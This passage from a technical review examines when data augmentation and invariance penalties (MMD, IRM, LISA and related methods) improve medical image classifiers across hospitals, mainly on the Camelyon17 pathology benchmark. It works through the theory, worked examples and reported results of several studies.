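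Reddy, Bachu and colleagues did not train the same diffusion model on confounded images, so their results don't show how much of the confounding it would have copied. Their fix also requires someone to know which features are misleadingly linked and to pick out the unconfounded images. If one site supplied all the tumour images in a hospital dataset, there might be no unconfounded images.

### What the successful cases have in common

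Augmentation reduced the bias from a confounder in these studies under four conditions:

1. **The edits reached the misleading feature.** The developer could leave the confounder unmeasured, but the edits had to alter the feature it acted through or make that feature independent of the label. Any other confounded features kept their bias.
2. **The label remained correct after the edit.** Shuffling pixels plausibly satisfied this for a sensor that responds to total light. An edit that made a malignant lesion look benign would not.
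3. **The source of the edits did not bring the confounding back.** Random numbers met this condition automatically. Feder and colleagues relied on matched patients, and Reddy, Bachu and colleagues on unconfounded images, so both needed extra information about the training data.
4. **The content kept roughly the same relationship to the label.** The digit and restaurant experiments ensured this by design. Feder and colleagues' theory guarantees the same error rate however hospitals assign patients to caregivers, but it assumes that each condition stays equally common and that the relevant medical content of notes about it does not change.

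## When does augmentation help in training across several hospitals?

With data from several hospitals, a developer can measure how the hospitals differ and train a model to ignore those differences. Adding augmentation should help most when edits to the data can reproduce the differences, as with colour, and least when the hospitals differ in their patients.

### What an invariance penalty adds

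Augmentation alone does not guarantee invariance, because a model can keep information about the stain in its representation as long as it labels the recoloured copies correctly. That information may cause errors when a new hospital's colours fall outside the range of the copies. An invariance penalty acts directly on the representation, so it still applies when every prediction is correct.

Carvalho and colleagues designed their penalty for anomaly detection, in which a model trains only on normal examples and must recognise anything else as abnormal. On Camelyon17, "normal" means tissue without tumour. A change of hospital is a particular problem for such detectors, because an unfamiliar stain can make healthy tissue look abnormal too. The method has four steps:

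1. Collect normal patches from the training hospitals. With three hospitals, there were 151,280 patches in roughly equal shares.
2. Train a network, called the encoder, to turn each patch into a representation Z that captures what normal tissue looks like.
3. During training, measure how much the representations differ between each pair of hospitals. Multiply the total by a chosen weight and add it to the loss.
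4. Score each new patch by how far its representation is from what the detector expects of normal tissue.

Step 3 requires a way to compare two sets of representations. Comparing their averages is not enough, because two hospitals could have the same average and a different spread. Carvalho and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarity within each hospital with similarity across hospitals:

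$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,w)]$$

Here z and z′ are the representations of two random patches from hospital P, and w and w′ are those of two random patches from hospital Q. The function k measures how similar two representations are. It is often the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two hospitals' representations have the same distribution, patches are on average as similar across hospitals as within them, and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are the same.

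The penalty adds up the MMD over all pairs of training hospitals:

$$\Omega = \sum_{e \neq e'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(Z \mid W=0,\,E=e),\ P(Z \mid W=0,\,E=e')\big)$$

where E is the hospital and W is 0 for normal tissue and 1 for tumour.

The weight on the penalty matters because an encoder could reduce Ω to zero by giving every patch the same representation, which would make tumours undetectable. Carvalho and colleagues illustrated this with handwritten 4s and 9s on three background colours. Without the penalty, the representations separated both the digits and the colours. With a weight of 5 they separated only the digits, and with a weight of 150 they separated neither.

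### Why the comparison must stay within a label

Take the earlier example in which tumours make up 80% of hospital A's patches and 20% of hospital B's. A perfect tumour feature would be 1 for every tumour patch and 0 for every normal one. Its overall distribution differs greatly between the hospitals, since it equals 1 for 80% of patches at A and 20% at B. With a Gaussian kernel that scores 0 and 1 as 0.61 similar, the squared MMD is

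$$2\,(0.68 + 0.32 \times 0.61) - 2\,(0.32 + 0.68 \times 0.61) \approx 0.28$$

A penalty on this difference would push the model away from the best feature it could have.

Forcing the overall distributions to match would also limit accuracy. A detector whose representations match perfectly has to flag the same share of patches, r, at both hospitals. It then misses at least 0.8 − r of the patches at A and raises false alarms on at least r − 0.2 of those at B. These error rates add up to at least 0.6, so the detector's average error rate across the two hospitals is at least 30%.

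Matching within each label avoids the problem. The perfect feature is 1 for all tumour patches and 0 for all normal patches at both hospitals, so the MMD within each label is zero.

Carvalho and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. If hospital and disease have a common cause, such as patient population, an invariant representation must be independent of the hospital within each label. Otherwise, it must be independent of the hospital overall. In anomaly detection the training data contain only normal tissue, so representations from different hospitals are compared within one label, but nothing makes the representations of tumours match. Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that matching normal tissue is sufficient if an anomaly doesn't affect the style features. This condition may not hold for stained tissue, where tumours tend to be more purple.

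The theorem also shows only that an invariant representation passes the test, not that every representation that passes is invariant. Like the selection procedure of Ilse and colleagues, the penalty can't detect a feature that is the same at every training hospital.

The theorem assumes that, within each label, the relevant content of the images is the same at every hospital. Under this assumption, patient populations can differ in how common tumours are, but not in what tumours or normal tissue look like. If one hospital's patients have a different type of tumour, even an ideal representation would differ between hospitals, and a penalty that matched tumours across hospitals would discourage that representation. The patient differences that Carvalho and colleagues raise as an objection to augmentation can therefore also cause problems for their own method.

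### Results with three training hospitals

Carvalho and colleagues added the penalty to six existing anomaly detectors. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs at the benchmark's two held-out hospitals.

| Detector | Validation hospital, no penalty | Validation hospital, with penalty | Test hospital, no penalty | Test hospital, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 0.771 | 0.782 | 0.735 | 0.759 |
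| Reverse Distillation | 0.707 | 0.714 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| CFA | 0.559 | 0.561 | 0.643 | 0.644 |
| MeanShift | 0.739 | 0.747 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| CSI | 0.571 | 0.624 | 0.541 | 0.611 |
| Red PANDA | 0.751 | 0.770 | 0.641 | 0.751 |

Every score rose, but by very different amounts. Red PANDA gained 0.110 at the test hospital, while CFA gained 0.001, far less than its variation between runs. The paper's text describes a consistent gain of 2% to 8%, which does not match this range. (The paper also reports results for two training hospitals, but its table for handwritten digits contains exactly the same numbers, so neither table is reliable.)

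The penalty helped about as much at the third training hospital as at the test hospital, with average gains across the six detectors of 0.043 and 0.042, respectively. One possible explanation is that the third hospital's images looked different from those of the other two training hospitals, and the penalty brought them closer together. Another is that the penalty made the detectors less sensitive to irrelevant variation of any kind, which is how Carvalho and colleagues explain the gains on familiar data. In either case, the results at the test hospital do not purely measure how well the detectors handle a new hospital.

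The gains were more even on a set of bird photographs whose environments differed by background (land or water). All six detectors improved on the rarer background, by 0.030 to 0.106. This fits the theory, since a background is easier to separate from a bird than a stain is from tissue.

Even with the penalty, no detector exceeded 0.79 at either held-out hospital. Tellez and colleagues reached at least 0.946 with stain jitter, but their detector was trained on labelled tumours, so the scores don't show whether augmentation works better than the penalty. Carvalho and colleagues did not compare the penalty with stain jitter on the same detector. They suggested combining the penalty with augmentation, either by generating more samples for an existing environment or by generating new environments, but tested neither.

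### Generating more images for an existing hospital

*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of the first suggestion. They trained a diffusion model on 302,436 labelled patches and 1.8 million unlabelled ones from Camelyon17's three training hospitals. One version of the model accepts only a label. Another also accepts a hospital, so a user can request a tumour patch in the style of a particular hospital.

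The generated images were divided equally among the hospitals and kept the original balance of tumour and normal tissue. A classifier was then trained on half real and half generated patches, without an invariance penalty. The experiment therefore tests whether extra images help on their own, but not whether they improve training that uses a penalty.

The best results came from also varying the colours of the generated images. Accuracy at the test hospital was 48.5% higher, in relative terms, than without any augmentation, but only 3.2% higher than with colour augmentation alone. If both figures are relative, colour augmentation alone improved accuracy by about 44%, so the generated images added little to a much simpler method.

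Generated images were more useful when some hospitals had few labels. Ktena and colleagues reduced the labelled patches from two of the training hospitals to 1,000 or 100 each, and left the third hospital's unchanged. Adding generated images then raised overall accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best and worst training hospital. The benefit was greatest with the fewest labels, where other approaches needed 100 times as many labelled samples to match the method's results. But the diffusion model had also learned from the unlabelled patches, which the ordinary classifiers never used, so some of the gain may come from extra real data rather than augmentation.

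Generated images could help a penalty in a similar way. If a hospital has many normal patches but few tumours, an estimate of the MMD between its tumours and another hospital's will be noisy. A generator could combine the hospital's style with tumours seen elsewhere. These images would add reliable information only if the hospital's tumours differ from the others only in style. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may fail to produce certain combinations of label and attribute, or may produce them incorrectly.

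In Carvalho and colleagues' experiment, each training hospital supplied about 50,000 normal patches from only ten slides, so a shortage of patches was not the main problem. More patches in the style of those slides would make the comparison between hospitals look more precise without showing how other patients' tissue varies.

### How many hospitals does invariant learning need?

The second suggestion, creating artificial environments, is attractive because invariant learning can require many environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) calculated how many IRM requires in a simple model. IRM looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every environment.

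In their model, the label y is 1 or −1 and produces two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The features z_c have the same relationship to the label in every environment. The mean μ_e and variance σ_e² of the features z_e depend on the environment. The input is a mixture of both groups of features, and the learner has unlimited data from each environment.

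When the mixture is linear, IRM needs more than d_e environments, where d_e is the number of environment-dependent features, z_e. If there are enough environments and they vary enough, any useful solution that satisfies IRM's condition ignores z_e. With d_e environments or fewer, there is generally a solution that satisfies the condition but uses z_e, and IRM would select it because it makes fewer training errors than the truly invariant model.

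An invented example with two environment-dependent features, darkness and sharpness, shows why. The table gives their average values for tumour patches. Normal patches have the same averages with the opposite sign, and the spread is the same everywhere.

| | Darkness | Sharpness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training hospital B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New hospital | −2 | −1 | −3 |

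Neither feature is stable by itself, but their sum has the same relationship to the label at A and B. The sum therefore passes IRM's test and would also pass an MMD comparison within each label. At the new hospital, its relationship to the label reverses. A third training hospital with averages of 1 and 0 would expose the problem, because the sum would average 1 there, unlike at A and B. No other combination of the two features would match at all three hospitals.

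Rosenfeld and colleagues confirmed the threshold in a simulation with six environment-dependent features. The stable features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the environment-dependent ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relationship to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM mostly behaved like plain training and failed badly when that relationship reversed. With more than six, it came close to the invariant model. Training was unstable, however, and needed careful tuning.

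By this count, Camelyon17's three training hospitals are enough for at most two environment-dependent features. Stain alone probably involves more than two, since both dyes can vary in amount and hue.

The results are worse when the input is a non-linear mixture. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that uses only stable features for images close to the training environments and all the features for other images. With 100 environment-dependent features and a suitable definition of "close", their model differs from the invariant model on fewer than four training images in a million, so the penalty is nearly the same for both. In an environment far enough from the training ones, their model behaves almost exactly like one from plain training. If the misleading relationships reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong almost every time.

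This proves that such a model exists, not that training would find it. Still, it shows that a low penalty at the training hospitals guarantees nothing about a very different hospital. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that environments covering the full range of variation would solve the problem, but plain training should then work just as well.

### What artificial hospitals can add

A developer could make one copy of hospital A's slides with darker haematoxylin, another with paler eosin and a third with a different hue, and treat each copy as a separate hospital. The copies must have different ranges of colour, because a penalty on differences between them would have no effect if every copy contained the same random mixture.

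In the linear model, a few such copies can be very effective. If one copy is slightly darker than the original, a feature that depends on darkness will be distributed differently in the copy and the original, so the penalty discourages the model from using it. A linear model that gives darkness no weight will also be unaffected by stains much darker than any in the copies. Training on the copies without the penalty would not guarantee this. A deep network might not extrapolate in the same way, as the non-linear result shows.

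The developer also knows which original each copy came from, so they can use a stricter penalty that requires the two versions of each patch to have the same representation, instead of only matching the overall distributions.

But recoloured copies provide information about colour only. Suppose that three features depend on colour and another three on the hospital's patients, such as tissue features that accompany tumours in only some patient groups. Three real hospitals and 100 recoloured copies make 103 environments, far more than the six features. The copies can rule out the colour features, but each copy has the same patient features as its original. Only the three real hospitals provide information about those, and by the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, three environments are not enough to rule out three features. Adding a thousand more copies would not help, because they would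 differ from the originals only in colour.

Artificial hospitals could still help indirectly. If the augmented copies account for differences in colour, the real hospitals only have to show the remaining differences. The three hospitals could then be enough in the linear model, with two patient features instead of three.

On Camelyon17, though, plain training with stain jitter already handles colour differences well, which leaves little for a penalty to improve. Combining a penalty with augmentation is more promising when edits can imitate the type of shift but not its full range. None of the studies discussed here has tested a penalty on artificial hospitals made from real tissue slides.

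### Mixing images from different hospitals

LISA instead blends images that have the same label but come from different hospitals. Each blend keeps a clear label, and its style lies between those of the two hospitals. Like matching within a label, this weakens the link between hospital and disease without blurring the difference between tumour and normal tissue.

Blending doesn't require the developer to know how the hospitals differ, but a blend can only fall between existing images. If the new hospital's stain is darker than any in training, no blend will be as dark, whereas stain jitter can produce images that are. This may be why LISA gained much less than stain jitter in the earlier comparison. Blending images of two patients' tissue also doesn't produce a realistic image of a third patient's tissue.

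LISA did better in a 2026 comparison by Bai, Su and Nie (2026), in *CIV-DG*. They used a vision transformer trained from scratch, and their own method also tries to account for patients' characteristics. Its penalty applies to prediction errors rather than representations. Within each patient group, the average error should not depend on the hospital:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y-\hat{Y} \mid \text{hospital, group}\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,Y-\hat{Y} \mid \text{group}\,]$$

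For example, the penalty would apply if the model overestimated tumour risk for older patients at one hospital and underestimated it at another. The table gives results on Camelyon17.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88.5% | 55.2% |
| LISA | 92.2% | 68.9% |
| Error penalty without patient groups | 91.3% | 63.5% |
| Error penalty, randomised control | 92.1% | 66.9% |
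| Full method (CIV-DG) | 93.2% | 70.5% |

Camelyon17 has no suitable patient data, so Bai and colleagues invented a patient variable with two values and selected images so that the variable was strongly linked to the hospital. The experiment therefore can't show that the method corrects for real differences between patients. The randomised control also achieved almost half of the improvement in worst-group accuracy that came from adding patient groups, so that part of the gain did not depend on using the right groups.

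A separate test on chest X-rays used the patients' real age and sex. The average AUROC was 0.801 with plain training, 0.829 with LISA and 0.842 with the full method. This is better evidence that recorded patient data can help. But the method assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of hospital is unrelated to any hidden confounder. An unrecorded illness that affects both referral and diagnosis would violate this assumption.

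### When hospitals label the same tissue differently

An invariance penalty can also be the wrong tool when hospitals use different diagnostic criteria, a case Slavutsky and Blei (2026) consider in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*. The same image can then have different correct labels at different hospitals, and no representation of the image alone can make the label independent of the hospital.

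Their method gives each training hospital its own adjustment γ_e:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x,e)}{P(Y=0 \mid x,e)} = \beta^{\top} f(x) + \gamma_e, \qquad \gamma_e \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Suppose a borderline patch has a shared score βᵀf(x) of 0.5. The probability of a tumour label is 82% at a hospital that diagnoses tumours readily (γ = 1) and 38% at a stricter one (γ = −1). The adjustment for a new hospital is unknown but equally likely to be positive or negative, so the model predicts tumour whenever the shared score is above zero.

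Recoloured copies can't help estimate these adjustments, because each copy keeps the label its original hospital gave it. The method also doesn't protect against an unfamiliar stain that changes f(x) itself.

Slavutsky and Blei report that their method had the highest accuracy on Camelyon17's held-out hospitals, ahead of plain training, IRM and two other invariance methods. They used a small network with two convolutional layers and did not compare their method with stain jitter. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the hospitals in this dataset differ in how they label tissue, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

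### Does the choice of method still matter with a pretrained network?

These comparisons use very different networks. Plain training scored 88.5% in the study by Bai and colleagues, but 65% to 70% in the earlier benchmark results. This difference is larger than the effect of most of the methods.

*HypCBC* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods of training a small classifier on features from DINOv2, a large network that was pretrained on general images and kept fixed. At the Camelyon17 test hospital, plain training reached an AUROC of 0.983. The other methods, which included general-purpose augmentation, IRM, CORAL and an MMD penalty, all scored between 0.981 and 0.984. With these features, augmentation and penalties had almost no room to improve on plain training.

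In a harder test with more room for improvement, Di Salvo and colleagues trained the same methods on two collections of retinal photographs and tested them on a third, which differed in cameras, grading rules and patients. Plain training scored 0.784, an MMD penalty 0.791 and AugMix 0.798, while IRM lowered the score to 0.756. Their own method scored highest, at 0.805. It trains the classifier to agree with a second one that receives only a two-number summary of each image, and it uses no hospital labels. They tested augmentation and the penalties separately, so the results don't show whether combining them would work better.
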